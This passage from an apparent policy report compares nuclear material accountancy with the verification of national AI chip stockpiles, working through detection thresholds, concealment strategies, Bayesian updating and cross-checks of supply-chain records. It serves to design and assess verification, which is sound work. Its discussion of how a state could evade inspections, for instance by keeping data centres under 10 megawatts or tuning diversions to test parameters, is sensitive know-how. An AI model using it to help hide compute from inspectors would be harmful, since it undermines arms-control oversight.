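| 8.0 tonnes | 0.5% | 40 kg | 66 kg | 132 kg | 16 |
| 5.5 tonnes | 0.5% | 28 kg | 45 kg | 90 kg | 11 |

Even in the most favourable row, a loss of 11 significant quantities could go undetected. In the first row, stealing 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 per cent to about 6 per cent. To detect a loss of 8 kg with 95 per cent probability, the plant would need a standard deviation of 2.4 kg, or 0.03 per cent of its throughput.

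The IAEA's detection targets used to allow for larger measurement errors at larger plants. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, until the mid-1980s the agency aimed to detect a loss of 8 kg of plutonium or 3.3 per cent of a plant's annual plutonium throughput, whichever was larger. The 3.3 per cent was the expected measurement error of 1 per cent multiplied by 3.3. For a plant that processed 30 tonnes of fuel a year, it came to no more than 8 kg. For a plant that processed 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, it would have been 264 kg, so inspectors could have met their target while missing enough plutonium for more than 30 bombs. The IAEA later phased out this target, and its 1991 criteria don't mention it.

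Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology brought the problem to wider attention in 1990 with *Are IAEA Safeguards on Plutonium Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?*, a paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a non-proliferation group in Washington. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* calls the paper seminal and notes that Miller blamed political obstacles as well as technical ones. The Office of Technology Assessment cites Miller when it concludes that measurement accuracy is the main limit and that better statistics can't remove it.

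In practice, inspectors also often lacked reliable figures for the operator's measurement errors, so they could not calculate $\sigma_{\text{MUF}}$ properly. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that inspectors therefore rarely had firm grounds to challenge an operator's declaration.

### Frequent balances

One objection to Miller's conclusion is that plants can calculate a material balance more often than once a year. In near-real-time accountancy, the operator measures or estimates the plutonium inside the process daily or weekly and gives the data to inspectors. Less material passes through the plant in a week than in a year, so the flow measurements add less error to each balance.

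Operators still have to measure the plutonium inside the process each time. At THORP, a large British reprocessing plant at Sellafield, it could approach 600 kg. Over 80 per cent of this may be in tanks where operators can measure it directly, but about 10 per cent may be in equipment such as evaporators, where they have to calculate it.

The following table shows the effect for a plant with 8 tonnes of throughput and 600 kg in process at every balance. It assumes a 1 per cent systematic error in the flows that lasts all year, independent errors in the inventories, and independent tests for a sudden loss. The alarm level for those tests is set to give a 5 per cent chance of at least one false alarm during the year. For a steady loss, the inspector adds up the year's MUFs and tests the total.

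| Balances per year | Inventory error | Smallest detectable sudden loss | Smallest detectable steady loss over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 269 kg | 269 kg |
| 12 | 2% | 78 kg | 269 kg |
| 50 | 2% | 81 kg | 269 kg |
| 12 | 0.5% | 34 kg | 264 kg |
| 50 | 0.5% | 21 kg | 264 kg |

Monthly balances make a sudden loss much easier to detect. Weekly balances help further only if the inventory measurements are accurate. With a 2 per cent inventory error, each extra balance adds a chance of a false alarm but hardly reduces the error of a single balance. If the inspector allowed a 5 per cent false-alarm rate for each monthly test, rather than for the whole year, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 46 per cent.

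Monthly balances make a steady loss no easier to detect than an annual balance does. When the inspector adds up the monthly figures for material unaccounted for (MUF), each closing inventory cancels against the next month's opening inventory, leaving the annual balance. The flow error doesn't cancel, because a 1 per cent bias adds the same 6.7 kg every month. The inspector can't distinguish that bias from a theft of 6.7 kg a month. If the flow errors were independent from month to month, the smallest detectable steady loss would fall to 94 kg with a 2 per cent inventory error.

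### Sequential tests

Near-real-time accountancy produces a series of MUFs, and statisticians have developed tests for patterns in them. The simplest test adds up the MUFs as they arrive. If there is no loss and the errors are independent, the running total moves away from zero roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of balances, whereas a steady loss makes it grow in proportion to the number itself.

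Page's test makes this comparison without a fixed starting date. In one common form, the inspector calculates

$$C_t = \max(0,\ C_{t-1} + \text{MUF}_t - k)$$

after each balance and raises an alarm if $C_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. The allowance $k$ is subtracted every time, so small random fluctuations don't build up, and the score can't go below zero, so a good year in the past can't hide a loss that starts now.

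Suppose the monthly $\sigma_{\text{MUF}}$ is 18 kg and the inspector chooses $k = 9$ kg and $h = 54$ kg. Leaving measurement error aside, a sudden loss of 70 kg raises the score to 61 and causes an alarm at once. A loss of 20 kg a month adds 11 to the score each month and causes an alarm in the fifth month, after 100 kg has gone. But a loss of 8 kg a month is below $k$, so the score stays at zero while 96 kg disappears in a year. A lower $k$ would catch this loss, but the inspector would have to raise $h$ to avoid more false alarms, which would slow the response to a large theft.

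No single test is therefore best against every kind of theft. A state that knew $k$ and $h$ could adjust its thefts to avoid detection. Running several tests at once can detect more kinds of theft, but it raises the false-alarm rate and makes that rate harder to calculate.

According to the Office of Technology Assessment, Rudolf Avenhaus and colleagues compared test procedures in 1984 and found that near-real-time methods might cut the detection threshold by up to a factor of ten, to between 15 and 30 kg. A 1985 study estimated the threshold for a large plant at about 17 kg for a sudden loss and 24 kg for a gradual one. Some experts thought 8 kg might be achievable for a sudden loss.

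The result for sudden losses is plausible, since weekly balances with a 0.5 per cent inventory error give 21 kg in the illustration above. The 24 kg result for gradual losses is harder to achieve. To detect a loss of that size over one year at a plant with 8 tonnes of throughput, inspectors would need a total standard deviation of about 7 kg, which is 0.09 per cent of the throughput, or about a tenth of the IAEA's expected error. This is possible only if they can measure most of the systematic error and correct for it.

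Inspectors can try to estimate a plant's usual bias by averaging its material unaccounted for (MUF) over several measurements, taken during a period when they are sure that nobody is diverting anything. They then compare later MUFs with this average. An operator could spoil the baseline by adding and removing material at random during the calibration, which would make the normal errors look larger than they are. The IAEA planned to look for such manipulation by comparing a plant's results with those of similar plants, but there are few large reprocessing plants, and most have unique designs.

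The same difficulty doesn't apply to large, sudden thefts. An IAEA study of Tokai, quoted by the Office of Technology Assessment, points out that inspectors have to find these quickly but don't need very accurate measurements. A gradual theft requires accurate measurements, but inspectors have more time to make them. This eases concerns about the speed of measurement, but it doesn't solve the problem of measuring accurately enough to detect a gradual theft.

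### Better instruments, seals and cameras

Better instruments reduce $\sigma_{\text{MUF}}$, and halving it halves the smallest detectable shortfall, whether the loss is sudden or gradual. The IAEA publishes target values for the random and systematic errors that laboratories should be able to achieve, and updates them as techniques improve. But the benefit depends on which measurement improves. In the imaginary plant, a perfect method for measuring waste would reduce $\sigma_{\text{MUF}}$ only from 78 to 74 kg.

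New instruments also need calibration against reference materials, and an error in a reference material affects every measurement that depends on it. Comparing results with those from a different method or another laboratory may reveal the error.

Inspectors also use seals and cameras, which don't measure plutonium. An intact seal shows that nobody has opened a container since its last measurement, so the inspector can keep using the old figure. A camera can record someone moving a fuel assembly or a can of plutonium powder. These tools help against sudden and gradual thefts of sealed containers, and their performance doesn't get worse as the plant's throughput grows.

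They are weaker in the part of the plant where plutonium is in solution. Thick shielding surrounds it, but in a large plant more than 1,000 pipes and other lines can pass through that shielding. Inspectors check the design during construction to rule out hidden routes, but IAEA experts have acknowledged that they can never be completely certain.

To get 8 kg of plutonium, a thief would have to remove about 4,000 litres of liquid from the dissolver, where the fuel has just dissolved in acid, but only 30 to 40 litres from the final evaporator. Watching the last stages closely is therefore especially useful. But inspectors can't easily express the benefit in kilograms, because the chance that a camera or a seal reveals a theft depends on the thief's method.

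### Plutonium stuck in the Tokai fuel plant

Several plants have had large discrepancies in their accounts. In May 1994, Japanese officials confirmed that about 70 kg of plutonium had built up as dust inside a reactor fuel plant at Tokai. Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for* (1994) reported that the operator had expected each of the plant's 17 glove boxes to retain about 1.5 kg, but three of them together contained 43 kg. Officials had known about the build-up since 1988.

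The Nuclear Control Institute described the plutonium as unaccounted for, and The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium* reported that the group wanted the plant shut down. The IAEA rejected that description. In a written answer, a British minister cited the agency's statement that the material was under full safeguards and had never been missing (Hansard, 1994).

The disagreement was partly about what it means to account for material. Everyone knew which glove boxes held the plutonium, but the measurement system had an official error of 10 per cent, and some engineers thought it could be 15. If these figures are standard deviations for the whole 70 kg, the error was between 7 and 10.5 kg. The smallest detectable shortfall would then have been 23 to 35 kg, or three to four significant quantities. The IAEA could reasonably conclude that the plutonium was in the plant, but measurements this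 imprecise could not have ruled out the theft of enough for a bomb.

### The 206 kg difference at Tokai

The nearby Tokai reprocessing plant had a larger discrepancy, which took longer to resolve. By September 2002, the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than the power stations had declared in the fuel they sent. This was a shipper/receiver difference, not MUF. The power stations had calculated how much plutonium their reactors made, and the plant measured it only after dissolving the fuel.

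In April 2003, Japan's science ministry published a revised account:

| Step | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Difference as first reported | 206 kg |
| In liquid waste that bypassed the measuring tank | −106 kg |
| Lost to radioactive decay before the fuel was dissolved | −29 kg |
| Stuck to pieces of fuel tube | −12 kg |
| **Remaining difference** | **59 kg** |

The corrections are more convincing than a general claim of measurement error because each has its own evidence. The estimate for the waste came from improved analysis of the liquid in the storage tanks, and included plutonium in waste that the plant had already turned into glass. To measure the plutonium stuck to the fuel tubes, the operator used a neutron detector it had developed with Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The decay was a known effect, but the accounts did not include it before 1994.

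The remaining 59 kg was about 0.9 per cent of the 6.9 tonnes of plutonium that the plant had processed, and the ministry considered it reasonable given the errors in the measurements and reactor calculations. A 1 per cent error on 6.9 tonnes would be 69 kg. The original difference was 3.0 times that, well above the alarm level of 1.645 times, and the revised difference is 0.9 times. This comparison is rough because the IAEA's 1 per cent applies to a plant's own balance, not to the reactor calculations. The remaining 59 kg is also more than seven significant quantities, so passing such a test doesn't show that no plutonium was taken.

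The delay is a bigger concern than the final number. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the agency agreed with Japan in 1996 to take random samples of the waste, and in 1998 gave Japan the results, which differed from the operator's declarations. The revised accounts came five years later, even though Japan was cooperating. The IAEA remained confident that nobody had diverted any plutonium, but it reached the explanation far too slowly to meet its one-month goal for detecting a diversion. The ministry expressed regret that the correction had taken so long.

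### Sellafield's figures and the THORP leak

In 2005, an annual British audit showed 29.6 kg of plutonium unaccounted for at Sellafield in the 2003/04 financial year, according to The Irish Times' *'Missing' Sellafield plutonium is auditing error, says UK*. The UK Atomic Energy Authority considered this within international standards and saw no reason to believe any plutonium was actually gone. A spokeswoman for the operator suggested in Dawn's *About 30kg of plutonium unaccounted for in UK* that some of it may have remained inside the plant.

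A report by edie, an environmental news service, put the 29.6 kg at about 0.5 per cent of throughput. This implies a throughput of about 5.9 tonnes and, at the standard of 1 per cent, a $\sigma_{\text{MUF}}$ of about 59 kg. The alarm level would be 97 kg, so 29.6 kg would be far too little to cause an alarm.

Frank Barnaby, a former British nuclear-weapons scientist, argued in BioEd Online's *Plutonium books don't balance UK plant* that Sellafield could not have proved that nobody had smuggled the plutonium out. The figures support him. The measured material unaccounted for (MUF) was 29.6 kg, with a standard deviation of 59 kg, so the 95 per cent upper limit on the true loss is about 127 kg, or 16 significant quantities. The accounts are also consistent with no loss. To argue that no theft had taken place, the operator had to rely on other evidence, such as guards and physical barriers.

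Sellafield had also reported 19 kg unaccounted for in 2003, according to the Huddersfield Examiner's *Plant loses plutonium*. If that was the previous year's figure, the two-year total was about 49 kg. Assuming the same throughput in both years, the standard deviation of that total would be about 83 kg even if the errors were independent. Two positive results in a row are therefore weak evidence of a loss, and a systematic measurement error would make them more likely.

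In April 2005, operators at Sellafield discovered that dissolved spent fuel had leaked from a broken pipe at THORP into a shielded cell. The fuel had left the process but stayed inside the building, so the loss was neither a theft nor an accounting error. *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) is a notice about the event. The 29.6 kg can't confidently be attributed to the leak, because that figure covers the year to March 2004.

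Inspectors cannot tell a leak from a theft using the material balance alone. At the plutonium concentration the Office of Technology Assessment gives for a dissolver, every 4,000 litres of leaked liquid removes about 8 kg of plutonium from the measured process. An alarm would alert inspectors to a problem, but they would have to look inside the plant to find the cause.

### Bulk material and items

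All these problems arise because plutonium in a reprocessing plant is bulk material. It is a liquid or a powder, so the operator has to measure it, and every measurement has an error. Items, by contrast, are separate objects that an inspector can identify and count, such as fuel assemblies and sealed cans. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, MUF should be exactly zero for a store that contains only items. If the records list 500 cans and an inspector finds 499, the cause must be a missing can or a mistake in the records, not measurement error.

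Material can change between item and bulk form. Spent fuel arrives at a reprocessing plant as a known number of assemblies and becomes bulk material when the operator cuts it up and dissolves it. The plutonium becomes items again when machines seal it into cans. Operators can measure less by keeping material in sealed items for as long as possible.

An exact count of items doesn't guarantee an exact amount of material. The 206 kg difference at Tokai could appear without any fuel assembly being lost, because the power stations had only calculated how much plutonium each assembly contained. The IAEA's reporting codes distinguish amounts a site measured itself from amounts it copied from another site's label. AI chips are also items, but converting even an exact count of them into H100e depends on each model's rating.

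Neither kind of accounting covers material that was never in the records. If a plant secretly processed 100 kg of plutonium and left it out of both its receipts and its shipments, its MUF would not change. A count of listed cans would also miss a can that was never on the list. In the 1990s, after the discovery of undeclared nuclear activities in some states, the IAEA began to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. It now treats finding undeclared material anywhere in a state as a separate objective from checking whether declared material is missing.

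## How large a hidden stockpile the interval allows

An outside analyst can't count a country's AI chips directly and has to estimate the total, with an error, much as a plant operator estimates the plutonium in a tank. The test for missing plutonium therefore also works on a declared number of chips.

Suppose that China declared its stock under an agreement. The analyst would subtract the declared total from an independent estimate and check whether error alone could explain the difference. The illustrative estimate for China was close to 2 million H100e, with a standard deviation of 450,000. Most of that uncertainty comes from smuggled chips. With normal errors and the same 5 per cent rates as in the plutonium test, the alarm level is 740,000 H100e. The smallest detectable shortfall is 3.29 standard deviations, or about 1.5 million H100e.

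The smallest detectable shortfall equals the width of the published 90% interval, which is its upper limit minus its lower limit. The two are equal because the interval leaves out 5 per cent at each end, and the test allows a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 5 per cent chance of missing a real shortfall.

| Hidden chips (H100e) | Probability of an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 145,000 | 9% |
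| 500,000 | 30% |
| 740,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 72% |
| 1,480,000 | 95% |

A country with 2 million H100e could thus declare only 500,000 and still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing. Few governments would take that risk, but a country that hid only 500,000 would have a 70 per cent chance of passing. If the inspectorate wanted false alarms only 1 per cent of the time, the smallest detectable shortfall would rise to about 1.8 million.

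### Skewed errors

The simulated interval for China was lopsided, running from 1.44 million to 2.82 million H100e around a median of 1.89 million. The median could therefore be about 450,000 too high or 930,000 too low. To keep false alarms at 5 per cent, the analyst should reject a declaration only if the median exceeds it by more than 450,000. To trigger an alarm 95 per cent of the time, the hidden stock has to be 1.38 million, enough to cover that margin even when the estimate is 930,000 too low. This is again the width of the interval.

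This result holds for any error distribution that stays the same whatever the size of the stock, not only a normal one. The skew does change the odds for smaller amounts. The hidden stock that would have an even chance of causing an alarm falls from 740,000 to 450,000.

If errors grow in proportion to the stock, so does the amount a state could hide. The upper limit of the simulated interval is 1.96 times the lower one, so the true stock would have to be 1.96 times the declared one for a 95 per cent chance of an alarm. A state that declared 1 million H100e could hide about 960,000, and one that declared 2 million could hide about 1.9 million. The figure of 1.5 million is reasonable for a stock of China's size but doesn't apply to a much larger or smaller one.

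### A bound from traced owners

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sets a rough limit on the largest hidden cluster by subtracting the chips that could be traced to an owner from the world total. Epoch AI puts that total at 20.2 million chips, probably in H100e, and traces 15.7 million of them to an owning company. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of this remainder could be traced too, which would leave a limit "on the order of a million" chips.

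The subtraction treats the world total of 20.2 million H100e as exact, so any error in that total carries over into the remainder, as it does with the leftover memory in Epoch's component model. If the total had a standard deviation of 5 per cent, for example, that would be 1 million H100e, as large as the bound, and the 90% interval would be 3.3 million wide. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is. A million is a sensible guess at how many existing chips lack a known owner, but it is too low as an upper limit on how many could be hidden.

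### What the hidden chips could train

The number of operations in a training run is

$$C = N \times v \times u \times t$$

where

- $N$ is the number of chips in H100e;
- $v$ is the speed of one H100e, assumed here to be $10^{15}$ operations a second, close to the H100's 16-bit rating;
- $u$ is the utilisation, the fraction of that speed that training achieves, assumed to be 40 per cent;
- $t$ is the length of the run, assumed to be 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds.

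Under these assumptions, 1.5 million H100e could perform about $5\times10^{27}$ operations. The largest published estimate for a training run as of September 2025 was about $5\times10^{26}$, so the hidden chips could train a model with ten times as much compute. Developers have probably completed larger runs since then. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above $10^{26}$ operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. If the largest run has grown fivefold, the hidden chips could still support one twice that size.

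More aggressive assumptions raise the result. If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that argues against building superintelligence, publishes a draft treaty. The treaty's notes assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation, described there as realistic but optimistic. Under these assumptions, each chip would do 2.5 times as much work, and the hidden stock could perform about $1.3\times10^{28}$ operations in 100 days.

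All these figures assume that the chips can work together. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough computing power for at least one laboratory to match American ones. A stock scattered over hundreds of buildings would be less useful for a single training run, though this disadvantage would shrink as developers get better at training across distant sites.

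### The precision needed to catch one run

Under the same assumptions, a run of $5\times10^{26}$ operations needs about 145,000 H100e. To detect that many missing chips at 5 per cent error rates, the analyst needs a standard deviation of about 44,000 H100e (145,000 divided by 3.29). That is 2.2 per cent of a stock of 2 million H100e, and about a tenth of the present error.

For a stock of 20 million H100e it is 0.22 per cent. The American stock is about that size. IFP, an American think tank, puts roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power in the United States, which would be 23 million of the estimated 31 million H100e sold by mid-2026. With a 10 per cent error on 20 million, the smallest detectable shortfall would be 6.6 million H100e. A Chinese analyst estimating the American stock from totals alone would therefore have more reason to worry than an American analyst estimating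 China's, even though the percentage error is smaller.

More data of the present quality wouldn't reduce the error enough. It would take 47 independent estimates with 15 per cent errors to bring the combined error down to 2.2 per cent, the level needed for the smaller stock, and about 4,600 to reach 0.22 per cent. The actual evidence consists of perhaps half a dozen data streams, which aren't independent. If 2 per cent of the error were common to all the estimates, the number needed for the smaller stock would rise from 47 to about 260, and if the common error were above 2.2 per cent, no number of estimates would be enough.

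Knowing the exact number of smuggled chips wouldn't be enough either, because the assumed error of 120,000 H100e in legal and domestic chips would remain. The smallest detectable shortfall would then be about 395,000 H100e, which could perform a run of $1.4\times10^{27}$ operations.

If an inspectorate accepted a 50 per cent chance of detection instead of 95 per cent, it could tolerate twice the error, or 4.4 per cent of a stock of 2 million chips. Those odds might still deter a state that expected severe consequences if caught, but they would do little to reassure a rival that feared the consequences of an undetected stockpile.

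### Choosing the threshold

The IAEA can use 8 kg of plutonium as its detection goal because a bomb needs roughly that much. AI has no equivalent quantity. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set numerical limits, and the level at which training would be banned varies a thousandfold. The table converts the lowest, second-lowest and highest limits, and the run used above, into numbers of chips. It assumes a 100-day run and a national stock of 2 million H100e.

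| Size of run (operations) | Chips needed (H100e) | Standard deviation needed | Share of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ | 290 | 88 | 0.004% |
| $10^{25}$ | 2,900 | 880 | 0.04% |
| $5\times10^{26}$ | 145,000 | 44,000 | 2.2% |
| $10^{27}$ | 290,000 | 88,000 | 4.4% |

Only the limits in the last two rows are close to what a national total could support. The lowest limit comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They would ban training above $10^{24}$ operations and monitor training above $10^{22}$. They chose low numbers because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms let developers get more from the same computing power. Some existing models had already exceeded the ban threshold, including DeepSeek-R1 at about $4\times10^{24}$.

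Scher and colleagues would forbid any cluster above 16 H100e outside monitored facilities, so enforcement would depend on finding clusters rather than on knowing the national total. According to the treaty notes on If Anyone Builds It, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach $10^{22}$ operations and two years to reach $10^{24}$.

Those two years suggest that any limit on chips is weaker against a patient state, which can use fewer chips for longer. A run of $5\times10^{26}$ operations needs 145,000 H100e for 100 days but only about 40,000 for a year. An agreement meant to prevent slow projects therefore needs a lower threshold than one meant to prevent sudden, fast ones.

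Analysts can also set the threshold as a share of the declared stock. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, does this in its scenario for an agreement between the United States and China. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, partly from the customer records of firms such as Nvidia and TSMC. It calculates that a project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

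For China, 1.5 per cent of 2 million is 30,000 H100e, a fiftieth of what the open-source interval allows. To detect a shortfall that small from totals alone, an analyst would need a standard deviation of under 0.5 per cent. The estimate of 98.5 per cent is therefore plausible only if the two countries can trace individual chips. Its plausibility also depends heavily on how complete the customer records are. Smuggled chips are the obvious difficulty, since their last genuine record may be a sale to a shell company in another country.

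### Growth in the stock

A limit set at a fixed number of operations gets harder to check as stocks grow. The next, illustrative table assumes a stock that starts at 2 million H100e and grows 2.6-fold a year, the world's growth rate, with a constant relative error of 22.5 per cent. China's stock may grow more slowly.

| Years from now | Stock (H100e) | Smallest detectable shortfall | Error needed to detect 145,000 H100e |
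|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 million | 1.5 million | 2.2% |
| 1 | 5.2 million | 3.8 million | 0.85% |
| 2 | 13.5 million | 10 million | 0.33% |

After two years, the run that needed 7 per cent of the stock would need about 1 per cent. If each year better algorithms also halved the computing power needed for the same capability, the required error would fall about fivefold a year instead of 2.6-fold.

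If the threshold were tied to the largest current run, and the largest runs grew as fast as the stock, the required percentage would stay the same. But the limit in an agreement meant to prevent a particular capability can't rise just because the industry has grown.

The uncertainty would grow more slowly if the parties began tracking new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip went into a monitored facility, the search for hidden chips would be limited to those that existed when the agreement began. The 1.5 million in the example would stay fixed while the declared stock grew. Waiting a year to start would raise it to 3.8 million.

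### Deliberate concealment

The errors considered so far are accidental and as likely to make an estimate too high as too low. A state that wanted to hide chips would favour the entries that outsiders measure least accurately, because a shortfall there is hardest to tell from ordinary error.

If an analyst could check each entry in the China total separately, the smallest detectable shortfall would be 395,000 H100e among legal and domestic chips, but about 1.4 million among smuggled ones. Making a well-measured entry more precise would do little to reveal chips that a state was hiding in another entry.

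Concealment also weakens the test directly. The calculation of 1.5 million assumes that every hidden chip still shows up in the independent estimate. If the evidence picks up only a fraction $f$ of the hidden chips, the estimate exceeds the declaration by an average of $fL$ when $L$ chips are missing, and the smallest detectable shortfall becomes

$$L = \frac{3.29\,\sigma}{f}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the estimate. If half the hidden chips escape the evidence, $L$ is about 3 million H100e, which is more than the whole estimated stock. The 1.5 million is therefore not an upper limit on what a determined state could hide.

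China does not control the accounts of Nvidia, TSMC or the foreign memory makers, so a hidden foreign chip is usually still counted in the world total, but under the wrong country. Domestic chips are easier to hide because the Chinese state oversees both the designer and the factory.

Nuclear inspectors have faced this kind of evasion. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the early IAEA system, built around declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections. Baker found no known major failure of the strongest later versions, although undiscovered failures wouldn't be in that record.

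### Evidence that chips are hidden

The smallest detectable shortfall of 1.5 million H100e reflects the quality of the evidence, and it would be just as large if China had declared every chip. China has made no declaration, so it can't yet have an undeclared stock in the sense used here. Smugglers hid chips from American export authorities, but China could still include them in a future total. Epoch AI notes that selling smuggled chips isn't illegal inside China.

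Direct evidence supports much smaller amounts. C4ADS identified 50 diverted shipments to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. At the $17,700 per H100e implied by the Supermicro case, that is about 760 H100e. The court cases and press reports that Epoch AI collected cover nearly 300,000 H100e, but two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of that total.

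A large hidden stock would also leave physical traces once it was running. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100e, so 1.5 million H100e would draw about 1.5 gigawatts. They consider satellite images reliable for detecting sites above 10 megawatts, largely because such sites need conspicuous cooling equipment. One image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. The equipment for 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre shipping container with nothing distinctive outside.

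A state that kept each site below 10 megawatts would need at least 150 sites for 1.5 million H100e, but only 15 for the 145,000 that one large run requires. Hiding 150 sites for years without a leak seems unlikely, but hiding 15 is easier to imagine. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e can't be ruled out. The 10-megawatt limit also comes from a single analysis. Chips in a warehouse use no power, so this evidence doesn't cover a stockpile held in reserve.

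### The probability of a hidden stock

The alarm test gives a yes or no, and it has no place for evidence such as satellite images. A Bayesian calculation does. The analyst first gives each possible size of hidden stock a prior probability, based on everything known before the comparison. The analyst then multiplies each one by how well that size predicts the data, and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent:

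$$P(H \mid \Delta) \propto P(H) \times e^{-(\Delta - H)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Here $H$ is the size of the hidden stock, $\Delta$ is the estimate minus the declaration, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the estimate.

Suppose a state declares 1.5 million H100e and the independent estimate is 2.0 million, with a standard deviation of 450,000. The difference of 500,000 is below the alarm level, so the declaration passes the test. The table shows what two analysts with different invented priors would conclude.

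| Hidden stock (H100e) | Trusting analyst, before | After the comparison | Suspicious analyst, before | After the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 64% | 30% | 24% |
| 150,000 | 15% | 19% | 35% | 39% |
| 500,000 | 10% | 17% | 23% | 35% |
| 1.5 million | 5% | 0.7% | 12% | 1.5% |

Both analysts now think a stock of 1.5 million very unlikely, although a stock that size is barely large enough for the test to detect reliably. Both have become slightly more suspicious, even though the declaration passed the test. They still disagree about as much as before, because the data barely help distinguish 150,000 hidden chips from none.

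Even if the estimate had equalled the declaration, the odds that 150,000 H100e were hidden, rather than none, would have fallen by only 5 per cent. With a standard deviation of 44,000 H100e, they would have fallen by 99.7 per cent.

Other evidence can change these probabilities in the same way. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists several kinds, including satellite and infrared images and checks of a data centre's design for hidden rooms. Suppose a search of satellite images has a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden stock of 150,000 H100e, an 80 per cent chance of finding one of 500,000, and a 95 per cent chance of finding one of 1.5 million. If the search found nothing, the trusting analyst's probability of no hidden stock would rise from 64 to 79 per cent. The probability of a hidden stock of 500,000 would fall from 17 to 4 per cent, but the probability of one of 150,000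 would fall only from 19 to 16 per cent.

However, the answer depends on the priors, and rival governments won't agree on them. An analyst can avoid part of the dispute by publishing how strongly the data favour each possible size of hidden stockpile over zero, so that each government can apply its own prior. The calculation must also include the chance that the estimate would miss a hidden stockpile. If that chance is high, a declaration that matches the estimate is almost as likely to come from a cheating state as from an honest one, and shouldn't reassure analysts much.

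## What access to records and inspections would add

An inspector who can read company records doesn't have to estimate the number of chips from dollar figures. A finished AI chip is a discrete item, like a sealed can of plutonium, so the inspector can check its serial number against a ledger.

| Record | Contents | Estimates it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry lot records | Wafers and working dies in each lot (a batch that moves through the factory together) | Wafer price, die yield |
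| Packaging logs | Packages started, passed and failed | Packaging capacity and yield |
| Memory shipments | Stacks sent to each customer | Market share, price per gigabyte |
| Sales ledgers | Chips by model, serial number and buyer | Chip price, product mix, hardware share |

An outside analyst who knows that a foundry made 1,000 H100 wafers can conclude only that they were enough for 31,000 to 52,000 chips. The foundry's test log records the number of working dies on every wafer. Performance ratings would also be less of a problem, because the parties could write one H100e value for each chip model into their agreement.

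But companies could still falsify entries or leave chips out altogether, and they may have no reliable records of chips from years ago.

### Matching one company's records with another's

Many false entries would contradict a record that another company holds. The next table tracks a hypothetical accelerator with two logic dies and eight memory stacks over one year. In this example, inventories start empty, the die yield is 70 per cent and the packaging yield is 97 per cent.

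| Records to compare | Honest figures | False entry that the comparison exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Dies tested; dies passed plus dies scrapped | 300,000 = 210,000 + 90,000 | Dies removed after testing |
| Dies shipped by the foundry; dies received by the packager | 210,000 = 210,000 | Dies sent to an undeclared packaging line |
| Dies received; dies mounted plus dies in store | 210,000 = 200,000 + 10,000 | Packages left out of the log |
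| Memory stacks bought; stacks mounted plus stacks in store | 850,000 = 800,000 + 50,000 | Packages left out of the log, or memory sent elsewhere |
| Packages started; packages passed plus packages failed | 100,000 = 97,000 + 3,000 | Packages removed before the final test |
| Packages passed; chips sold plus chips in stock | 97,000 = 95,000 + 2,000 | Chips left out of the sales ledger |
| Chips sold; chips registered at data centres | 95,000 = 95,000 | Chips diverted after the sale |

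Suppose the packager leaves 10,000 packages out of its log and secretly sells the chips. The log then accounts for only 180,000 dies and 720,000 memory stacks, so the store should contain 30,000 dies and 130,000 stacks. An inspector would find only 10,000 dies and 50,000 stacks. To hide the gap, the packager would need the foundry to understate its shipments by 20,000 dies and the memory maker to understate its sales by 80,000 stacks.

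False failures are harder to catch. If the packager records 5,000 working chips as failures, every row still balances, because a failed package uses as many parts as a good one. The recorded yield would drop from 97 to 92 per cent, which might look odd, but the safest precaution is to keep all failed packages until an inspector has counted and destroyed them. A foundry could hide false failures more easily because die yields vary more. Writing off 15,000 working dies would lower its recorded yield only from 70 to 65 per cent. Turning those dies into chips would still take 60,000 memory stacks, so inspectors could also use the memory records to catch the false entries.

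Inspectors should match records by lot or serial number, because totals can disagree for innocent reasons. If dies take two weeks to reach the packager, about 8,000 of the 210,000 will be in transit at any time. These would appear to be missing if inspectors compared only totals, but lot records would show which shipment they were in.

All these comparisons are much more convincing when the two companies answer to different governments. An Nvidia chip may contain dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, and its buyer may be in a third country. A government that wanted to falsify records along the whole supply chain would need help from companies it doesn't control.

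### How many records to check

Inspectors don't have to check every chip. If a share $p$ of the records is false, a random draw misses the false ones with probability $1-p$, and $n$ draws all miss them with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, that probability has to be 5 per cent, so

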